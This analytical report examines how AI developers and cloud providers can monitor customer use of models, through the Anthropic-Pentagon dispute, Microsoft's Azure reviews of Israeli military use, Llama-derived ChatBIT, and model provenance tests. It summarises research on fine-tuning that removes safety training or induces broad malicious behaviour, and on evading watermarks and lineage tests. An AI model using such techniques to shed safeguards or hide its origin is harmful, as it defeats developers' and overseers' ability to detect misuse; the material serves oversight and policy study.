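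The Pentagon's best argument is that elected politicians and the officials they appoint should make military decisions. They answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while Anthropic's executives answer mainly to the company's owners. It is not obvious why a supplier should be able to forbid a lawful use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

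Vague limits also cause practical trouble. The official who spoke to Axios said that both bans had a large grey area around them, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with Anthropic over each use. For example, a ship's defences might have to fire at an incoming aircraft before a person could react, and the crew might not know whether anyone was aboard. Intelligence officers who study foreign communications inevitably come across Americans. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic's policy covered either case, and a commander would want to know before the fighting started.

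Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Because the policy was only contractual, a commander who could not reach Anthropic could have used Claude anyway and argued about the contract later. Still, the Pentagon understandably disliked an arrangement in which officers might have to choose between breaking a contract and losing time.

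These worries grow when the model is part of a larger system. If Claude refused a request in a chat window, an analyst could rephrase it or do the work by hand, but a refusal inside an automated defence system might make the whole system fail before anyone understood why. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. At the hearing in May, Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

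But unpredictability also supports Anthropic's position. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not reliable enough for them, and Anthropic knew more than its customers about how the model failed. An aircraft manufacturer that told the air force not to exceed a certain speed would not be claiming command of it. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but its objection was mostly that the law had not kept up with the technology. In a democracy, Congress would normally correct that.

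All this gives the Pentagon good reasons to buy its AI from someone else. Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The Pentagon replied that ending its own contract would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. That is a real difficulty, but Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules appear to have ways of handling subcontractors. The case for labeling Anthropic a security threat is much weaker than the case for not renewing its contract.

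### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some of the terms. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearances.

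On paper, this gives OpenAI more visibility and control than Anthropic had. If OpenAI runs its own classifiers, it can block a request and perhaps notice a pattern. It can also change the classifiers without waiting for a new model.

How much this helps depends on details OpenAI has not made public. The cloud servers may not be OpenAI's own. Claude Gov also reached the Pentagon with the help of cloud companies, and Anthropic had no access to it there. OpenAI's staff would need permission to enter the classified system and see what its safeguards had flagged. Even then, a cleared employee who discovered a violation might not be allowed to describe it to OpenAI executives who lacked clearances.

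The cloud-only rule should keep OpenAI's models off the computers inside drones and missiles, which may have to work without a connection. But it would not physically prevent a model in a data centre from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a weapon. OpenAI's classifiers would have the same trouble recognising surveillance as a model trained to refuse it.

In a memo to staff on 27 February, which the technology site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, they give OpenAI at least some chance of noticing misuse, which Anthropic did not have.

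The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's original complaint. Unlike Anthropic, a company that runs live safeguards can interfere during an operation, and a badly tuned classifier could block a lawful request. The Pentagon accepted this risk from OpenAI, which had agreed to all lawful uses. It seems to have cared more about whether a supplier claimed the right to refuse than about whether the supplier could interfere.

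## Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Microsoft was better placed to see what the Israeli defence ministry did with its products, because much of what the ministry bought ran in Microsoft's own data centres. But in May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no misuse. It cut off some services four months later, after journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

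The ministry mostly used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for storage and computing. It also bought translation and speech-to-text tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had less access than Microsoft to evidence of how the model was used, because the military bought it through Azure. OpenAI told journalists that it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

### The first review

In January 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported on leaked commercial records. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of army units had bought Azure services, and by March 2024 the army was using 64 times as much of Azure's AI as before the war in Gaza. In February, the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cited an Israeli intelligence officer who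 said the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance.

Microsoft's employees and members of the public raised concerns about such reports. Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May with the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

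Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. These gaps were significant, since the leaked records indicated that about a third of the army's purchases were for air-gapped systems.

*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish the firm's report. Microsoft also did not answer when the reporters asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

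### The August investigation and the second review

On 6 August 2025 the same three outlets published a much more specific account, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, moved recordings of millions of calls to a separate area of Azure. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said that the unit's recordings had been used to help plan airstrikes in Gaza.

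Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. Nine days later, it opened a second review because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, and a consulting firm provided technical help.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the investigators had so far found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including evidence of the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The investigators had not read any of the ministry's content. They had examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

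Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including specific storage and AI services. It has not said which ones, and it has not described the finding consistently. Smith wrote only that evidence "supports elements" of the reporting. In a later statement, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*, the company said that some of the ministry's use had violated the terms of service. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, returned to the more cautious wording.

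Microsoft published that summary in June 2026, nine months after the shutdown, which has caused some confusion about dates. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice organisation, places Microsoft's confirmation in June 2026 and says that it led to the shutdown.

### Where the evidence came from

The table lists each source of evidence in this case, with an assessment of what would have been left if the ministry had done the same work on its own machines.

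| Evidence | What it contributed | On the ministry's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Nothing, because Microsoft did not read it | Out of Microsoft's reach |
| Billing and account records | The amount and location of storage, and the use of AI services | Records of what the ministry bought, but not how much it used unless the machines reported it |
| Staff knowledge | Emails, messages and interviews | Available if Microsoft's staff installed or supported the system |
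| Journalists and whistleblowers | What the data was and what the unit did with it | Still available, though with fewer leaked records of use |

The recordings would have been the best evidence of surveillance. Smith gave Microsoft's promises to customers, rather than any technical barrier, as the reason for not opening them. That is a serious reason, because a cloud company that searched a government's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would soon lose its other customers' trust, and the people on the recordings might not want Microsoft's lawyers listening either. But the promise also meant that Microsoft could have to rely on a newspaper to learn about evidence stored on its own servers.

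Billing records are less intrusive but ambiguous. A bill for 11,500 terabytes could be for phone calls, drone video or backups. Heavy use of speech-to-text and translation makes phone calls more likely, because drone video contains little speech. Knowing who holds the account also helps. The journalists reported that Microsoft's internal data tied several subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. A signals-intelligence unit with a huge archive and a large transcription bill should have prompted questions even without a leak.

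On an isolated network, most of this would disappear. Microsoft would know that the unit had bought a speech-to-text program, but not whether the program transcribed ten calls a day or a million. Purchase records establish little on their own. The journalists could not tell from the records leaked in January how any unit used the tools, or whether GPT-4 ran on air-gapped systems.

Microsoft's staff probably knew more than the company's bills showed. Its engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200 while they designed the system, and some had served in the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The ministry also bought 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024.

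The first review did not bring this out, even though it included interviews with dozens of employees. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not confirmed this, and there are more innocent explanations. The reviewers may have interviewed the wrong people or asked only about targeting. Some employees may also have held Israeli security clearances that limited what they could tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon could face the same restriction.

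A supplier's staff can still know a fair amount about how a customer uses a system when the work moves to the customer's machines. A customer that installs a complicated system in its own building may need more help from the supplier's engineers than one that rents it. But once the customer's technicians can run the system, the supplier's staff have no reason to visit.

Whistleblowers inside the customer's organisation are the source of information least affected by where the software runs. An intelligence officer who disapproves of a programme can talk to a reporter whether the recordings are in the Netherlands or on an army base. But outsiders cannot easily check what anonymous sources tell journalists, and the sources may have their own motives. In this case Microsoft could check the sources' account against its own records. It would have had much less to check against if the system had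 been on the ministry's servers.

### What "no evidence" is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something. Let *p* be the probability of misuse before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would detect misuse if there were any. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of misuse after it finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

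If misuse initially seems 50% likely, and a search that would detect it nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability of misuse falls to about 9%.

Now suppose that any misuse has a one-in-three chance of being on isolated systems, which the search cannot cover. This figure comes from the army's purchases, which are only a rough guide to where misuse would be. If the search would detect misuse elsewhere half the time, *d* is one third and the probability falls only to 40%. Even a perfect search of the other systems would leave it at 25%. An army has good reason to keep its most sensitive work on isolated networks, so one in three may be too low. If the chance were four in five, a perfect search of the other systems would lower the probability only to 44%.

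Microsoft deserves some credit for disclosing what it could not see. But the disclosure came near the end of a statement that had already announced the finding twice, and Microsoft concluded that it believed it had honoured its human rights commitments. Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story was that Microsoft "denies use to harm people in Gaza". Microsoft had not quite denied this, but readers could easily take its statement that way.

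Microsoft's first review seems to have failed mainly because it did not search well enough in places that Microsoft could reach. The limits that Microsoft disclosed do not explain what it missed. IPJC cites Microsoft's inability to see into customers' own servers as a sign that its checks are ineffective, but the data at issue was on Microsoft's servers, and the storage bills and emails were Microsoft's too. The first review could have examined the same kinds of records, and the Associated Press had already published an officer's claim that the military used Azure for mass surveillance.

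The August report made that search easier by naming a unit, a country and a type of data. With those details, investigators can check particular accounts and messages, whereas in May they had a broad question about dozens of units. That is a fair excuse for missing something, but also a reason to be cautious about a finding of "no evidence" made without such details.

The second review contradicted only half of the May statement, by finding evidence that the ministry had used Azure in ways the terms of service prohibit. Microsoft has not publicly revisited whether its technology helped to harm people in Gaza, and it would have difficulty determining this from its business records. A storage bill doesn't show whether an officer listened to a recording before choosing a target, and the army uses its own targeting systems. Microsoft might not be able to tell even by reading the stored files.

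### After the shutdown

Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, described the shutdown as a private company using a "kill switch" against a state's surveillance programme. Microsoft had the power that the Pentagon wrongly feared Anthropic had. If the unit had run the system on its own servers, Microsoft could have ended support and stopped selling to it, but the system would probably have kept working.

Disabling the services may not have achieved much. Fifty days passed between the August report and Smith's announcement. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites Guardian reports that the data appeared to have left the country after the August report and that Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft acknowledges reports that the ministry planned to use a competitor. If the ministry did move the data, the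 surveillance continued and Microsoft could no longer learn about it even from billing records.

The inquiry also extended to Microsoft's Israeli office. Its head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. The June summary does not mention these departures.

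The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported the end of the inquiry on 5 June. Microsoft promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them, examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, review its policies periodically, and give staff more guidance. It had already opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures could all help with software on customers' own machines, because they rely on what Microsoft's employees know rather than on what its servers record. But Microsoft did not commit to checking billing records for warning signs, although such checks might have caught this case earlier.

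The digital-rights group Access Now, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft, in their *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, to publish the review in full, disclose which services it had suspended, and end any work that contributes to grave abuses. The June summary met few of these demands. Microsoft says that it enforced its terms without breaking its privacy promises, and that it will continue its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

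In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), shareholders object that Microsoft acted only after press reports. They add that it fired four workers who had joined protests in 2025, which could discourage others from speaking up. Globes writes that protesters had broken into Smith's office, so it is not clear that the firings were punishment for reporting concerns. Still, a company that depends on its staff to notice misuse has to worry that such firings will discourage them from reporting it.

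The shareholders' proposal asks the board to assess how well Microsoft's checks prevent, identify and address misuse by customers. A similar proposal won just over 26% of the vote in 2025. Shareholders vote on the new one on 8 December 2026, and the board recommends rejecting it, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). The most useful figure in the assessment might be the number of misuse cases Microsoft had found before an outsider alerted it.

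## Models that are downloaded and altered: Llama and its derivatives

Researchers linked to China's army built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Unlike Microsoft, which could at least switch off the Israeli unit's subscriptions, Meta had no service to switch off.

### ChatBIT

In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers who had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Some of the researchers worked for institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The team designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects, and hoped to try it later on strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions.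 The researchers did not specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do.

Some coverage exaggerated ChatBIT's abilities. Tom's Hardware claimed in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* that ChatBIT reached around 90% of GPT-4's performance. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) attributes that figure to Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that also descends from Llama. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on military questions, as would be expected of a model trained on 100,000 military dialogues.

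Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, dismissed those dialogues as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most models. But fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, because it builds on the language ability and general knowledge the model gained in its initial training. Meta had already paid for that initial training, which costs more than fine-tuning.

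Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta also said that it took measures to prevent misuse, but none of them worked on a copy on someone else's computer. Meta could not block ChatBIT, alter it or see what anyone asked it. It could have sued an institute of the Chinese army, with little prospect of success, or stopped publishing new models, which would have denied them to everyone else too. Meta continued to publish models. Llama 3's policy also bans military use, but RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that the ban remains difficult to enforce.

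Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found several similar projects in Chinese journals and conference papers. Researchers at the state aircraft company AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that this raised their scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31%. Other researchers were studying Llama for police work in the city of Yueqing. Neither Reuters nor Cheung suggests that Meta discovered any of these projects. A search of publications would miss a military laboratory that adapted Llama and published nothing.

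Published accounts leave it slightly unclear which version of Llama ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang identify Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. Cheung also mentions Llama 2, then describes the first Llama's research paper. The version could matter legally, because Meta initially released the first Llama for research and non-commercial use. A technical test might settle the question, but someone would need to examine ChatBIT's weights or query it.

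### Fine-tuning with and without the developer

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. The customer uploads examples, and the altered weights stay on those servers. The developer can search the examples for dangerous material before training, put the altered model through the same safety tests as the original, and refuse to run it if the results are bad. It can also monitor what the customer does with the model afterwards.

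When a customer fine-tunes downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer doesn't see the training examples or the altered model. It may never learn that the customer altered anything.

Even when the developer hosts the training, customers have been able to override safeguards through fine-tuning services, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary data can also damage safety training by accident, which a search for dangerous examples would miss. Safeguards meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can be even more fragile. Researchers have broken some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

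The effects can also spread well beyond the subject of the training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice about unrelated topics. Those researchers chose flawed code on purpose, but a company that trained a model on its own old code, which contained security holes, might conceivably get a milder version of the same effect.

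The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, gives a less alarming example of well-meant training with unintended effects. While Cursor was training Composer 2 on realistic coding tasks, the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tools except the terminal. Cursor was watching for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. The report is about programming ability and user experience, so it is poor evidence about refusals, but it suggests that a customer could easily miss a change in behaviour it was not looking for.

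Testing the finished model is therefore more useful than inspecting only the fine-tuning examples. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, and the share of dangerous requests the model answers rises from 1% to 5%. Nobody could discover this by reading the letters. But if the hospital tried 100 such requests on each version, it could expect about one answer from the original and five from the altered model, a clear enough warning to investigate.

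A developer that hosts fine-tuning can run such a test on every customer's model. With a downloaded model, the hospital would have to think of running the test itself. Its staff wanted better discharge letters and have little reason to ask the model about nerve agents.

### Kimi inside Cursor's product

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but did not mention this when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. He routed Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer and saw that it was addressed to a model whose name included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

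Cursor quickly closed the gap Fynn had used, but Lee Robinson, one of its vice presidents, confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model themselves. Both accounts could be true, though VentureBeat's is more detailed.

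In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat, however, questioned whether Cursor had originally met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi.

The arrangement falls between the two kinds of fine-tuning described above. Cursor trained and ran its model on a platform owned by Fireworks, which had not developed Kimi. Fireworks was in a position to know which model Cursor had started from. Moonshot relied on what Fireworks or Cursor chose to tell it, and Cursor's paying customers learned which model it was from Fynn.

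Fynn's discovery also depended partly on Cursor's carelessness. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and Fynn suggested that it should at least have renamed the new one. If Cursor had done so, anyone who suspected a connection would have had to recognise Kimi from its behaviour.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

There are two main ways to recognise a model that has lost its label. The first is a watermark, which the developer adds on purpose. Bengio and colleagues give the simple example of training a model to state its name when asked who it is. Developers can also hide a subtler pattern in the weights. The second is a fingerprint, which, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines it, comes from characteristics the model already has, such as patterns in its weights or answers.

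Developers must add watermarks before release, so watermarks don't help with models already in circulation. Someone who suspects a watermark may also be able to remove it. Tse and colleagues write that people can, with some effort, defeat both watermarks and methods for tracing a model's ancestry, but these techniques make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

Fingerprinting works best when the investigator has the suspect model's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a method that compares geometric patterns in two models' weights, and argues that tests based on answers alone fail in many cases. But a company that has hidden a model's origin is unlikely to hand over the weights, so an outsider can usually only ask the model questions and compare its answers with another model's.

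### A test of descent, step by step

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was derived from another, using only the models' outputs. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, so an altered model's outputs should match its parent's more often than they match those of unrelated models.

The tester first collects control models, which do similar work to the suspected parent but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. The tester then gives every model the same random prompts and records only the first token of each response. That token must be hard to predict from the prompt. Almost any model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is not evidence that one model descends from another.

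Next, the tester counts how often the suspect agrees with the parent and with each control. Suppose that there are 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The suspect gives the same token as the parent 520 times, and the same token as the closest control 430 times. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.52 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1000) ≈ 4.0

where 0.475 is the average of the two rates of agreement. If the suspect really agreed with both models equally often, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur only about three times in 100,000.

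The tester repeats the calculation for the other nine controls and concludes that the suspect descends from the parent only if the parent clearly beats every control. A fluke is more likely in ten comparisons than in one, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the usual 5% standard. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.5%, which this example easily meets. If the closest control had matched 500 times instead of 430, the smaller gap would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and the test would not show descent.

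Two medical models from unrelated companies may agree often because both learned from the same textbooks. If the controls are all general-purpose models, the test may wrongly indicate that one medical model descends from the other. The test depends heavily on good controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on a varied collection of small models, fewer than 10% of the test's positive findings were correct.

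*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by choosing better questions. The method is named after the way scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts, by looking for variants that copyists passed on. It searches a large set of multiple-choice exam questions for those that the parent model answers wrongly but confidently, giving the same answer even when the options are reordered. It also checks that an unrelated model seldom chooses the same wrong answer. Unrelated models often share correct answers, but a model that shares many of the parent's unusual errors was probably derived from it.

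One demonstration compared two models' answers to four-option questions with those of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of the two was derived from Qwen and the other was unrelated. On 40 randomly selected questions, the derived model matched Qwen's answer 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times. On 40 questions selected by the new method, the derived model matched 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times, the number expected from random guessing.

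### How often the tests are wrong

The table gives published results for these two tests and two others. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small spelling changes to programming questions shift two models' answers in similar ways. It also quotes results for an older test based on a model's internal calculations.

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Derived models it finds | Errors |
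|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | First token of answers to 3,000 prompts | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive findings are wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 40 questions, each in four orders | 88% | Flags 1% of unrelated models |
| Han and colleagues | 200 responses | 40% | Flags 1% of unrelated models |
| Older test quoted by Han and colleagues | Access to the model's internals | 63% | Flags 1% of unrelated models |

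These figures come from different collections of models, so the table is not a ranking. Nikolić and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion weights and Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

Results also depend heavily on how the models are compared. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test by Nikolić and colleagues on their own collection, it found only 19% of derived models at the 1% error rate. Much of the shortfall arose because many suspect models received their questions in a chat format and their parent models did not. When every model received the same plain format, the best of the older tests found 82% and the new one found 90%. An investigator testing a commercial product usually can't choose the format, so the comparison with mixed formats is probably more realistic.

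Asking more questions only partly solves the problem. When Nikolić and colleagues raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on the smaller models, they found 77% of the derived models instead of 56%. But the share of positive findings that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the test started to pick up faint similarities unrelated to descent.

A 1% error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose Meta tested 1,000 commercial products, 20 of which secretly contained Llama. The test by Zhang and colleagues would find about 18 of the 20, but it would also flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. With the test by Han and colleagues, most would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against attributing a model or taking action against anyone based on their scores alone, and recommend checking the scores against licences, development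 records and other technical evidence.

The odds are much better if there is already reason for suspicion. A leaked file name like the one Fynn found would narrow 1,000 products to one, and the test could then confirm the connection.

Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against someone who knew about them and was trying to evade them. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that very heavy retraining could erase the resemblance. Composer 2 might be such a case, since Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing that went into it came from Kimi. But retraining on that scale is expensive, and a company that can afford it can often afford a licence.

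### Copies that no outsider can question

All of these tests require access to the suspect model's weights or outputs. Anyone can download a published model and compare its weights, and anyone with an account can send prompts to a model that a company sells access to. If an altered model stays on a private network, outsiders can't get its weights or outputs, and the developer has no particular reason to suspect that the copy exists.

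Attestation can prove to a developer that a customer has not altered its model, but it does not help here because anyone who holds readable weights can run the model without asking the developer for a key.

A watermark in the wording might help a developer recognise text from a privately run model if that text becomes public, but Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove the watermark from an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, or avoid it by changing how they run the model. A propaganda office that did this could publish thousands of articles without revealing which model wrote them.

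An insider could do better, because the test by Zhang and colleagues needs only 160 answers, which a disgruntled employee could collect in an afternoon and carry out on a sheet of paper. An official inspector could do the same with permission. Checking a model took 38 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so a developer with a contractual right to inspect could do so quickly, although people who download a model under a standard licence don't normally sign such contracts.

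Even a perfect fingerprint test would show only where a model came from, and the researchers behind ChatBIT disclosed that themselves. It would not show what the army did with ChatBIT, if anything, which matters more. Finding that out would require records of the prompts or a witness.

The tests are more useful for repairs. If Meta found a dangerous flaw in one version of Llama, it could use them to look for published models derived from that version and warn the people responsible for them. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that large organisations do this internally, since their teams may not know which model a colleague's product started from. Owners of private copies would still have to see a public warning and act on it.

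### Indirect signals

Tse and colleagues propose three ways to learn something about misuse of a downloaded model without seeing it:

- Developers can study abuse of similar models that run on hosted services, and infer what people are probably doing with the downloadable ones.
- They can monitor altered versions that people share publicly.
- Developers, platforms and others can warn each other about incidents and coordinate their responses.

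Hosted models may be the best of these sources. Anthropic's records of the 2025 espionage campaign described in detail how attackers can use a model to break into networks, and some of those methods should work with other models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Criminals' use of hosted models this year is therefore a reasonable guide to what they will be able to do with downloaded models next year. But this evidence is biased, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid hosted models.

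Public sharing sites such as Hugging Face are easier to watch. A developer can search them for versions of its model whose owners advertise removing the safeguards. This matters because most people lack the skill or equipment to alter a large model themselves, but one capable team can publish an altered version for everyone else. The site can take such a model down, which makes it harder to find but doesn't affect copies people already have.

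The sites' own rules are not very reliable either. Tse and colleagues note that when someone alters a model and uploads it again, the original restrictions on its use often don't carry over. A small company might then download the altered model without learning that the original developer had banned its use in the company's line of work.

Warnings shared between organisations would work only if someone had noticed an incident and could identify the model involved. ChatBIT was a comparatively easy case because its makers had described it in print. Cheung's method of reading what Chinese military researchers publish would be worth adding to the list, since it needs few resources and no access to anyone's computer.

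Tse and colleagues write that indirect signals can reveal some kinds of misuse but "do not close the visibility gap", and that monitoring of open-weight models remains underdeveloped. They also do not settle who is responsible when somebody alters a published model and causes harm with it, although EU law treats a company that changes a model substantially enough as its new provider.

They therefore want developers to do more before release. A developer should, in their view, judge a model by the most dangerous thing a well-equipped team could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves at release. It can also publish in stages. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, did this with its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security organisations first tested the model under controlled conditions, then more people gained access through a hosted service. Z.AI published the weights last, so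 it could still have withheld them during the earlier stages.

### The case for publishing weights

Despite these weaknesses, publishing a model has considerable benefits. Outsiders can study a published model far more thoroughly than a hosted one. They can check the developer's claims about it, whereas Anthropic's customers mostly have to take its word for what Claude's safety tests found. Outsiders can also examine how a published model works internally and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Much of the research in this section was possible only because developers had published hundreds of models for researchers to compare.

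Customers who download a model also depend less on its developer. A company that had downloaded a model could have kept working through the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5. A clinic with a poor internet connection can run a model on its own computer, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can train a model to serve them better. Security teams can adapt a model to defend their own networks without sending details of the networks' weaknesses to an outside company.

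Publishing a model may also add little danger if people could have got a similar one elsewhere. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. Llama's marginal risk in the case of ChatBIT was hard to judge in 2024, when Chinese developers had fewer strong models of their own. By March 2026, a leading American software company had chosen a Chinese open-weight model over every model American developers had published. The Chinese army would now have plenty of alternatives if Meta withdrew every copy of Llama.

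This argument is much weaker for a model with a dangerous capability that no other available model has. It also offers little reassurance where the harm is already happening. According to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children.

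## European duties to monitor models and report incidents

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers that sell the most powerful models in the EU to track and report serious incidents. It makes no exception for copies on customers' servers, where the developer may be unable to see how the model is used. But customers often have no duty to tell the developer about an incident.

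### Who is responsible when a bank runs a model

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

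Suppose a developer licenses such a model to a bank in Milan, which runs it on its own servers as part of a system for assessing loan applications. The developer is the provider of the model. The company that built the loan system around the model is the provider of that system, and the Act also calls this company a downstream provider. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. If the bank's programmers built the system, the bank is both downstream provider and deployer.

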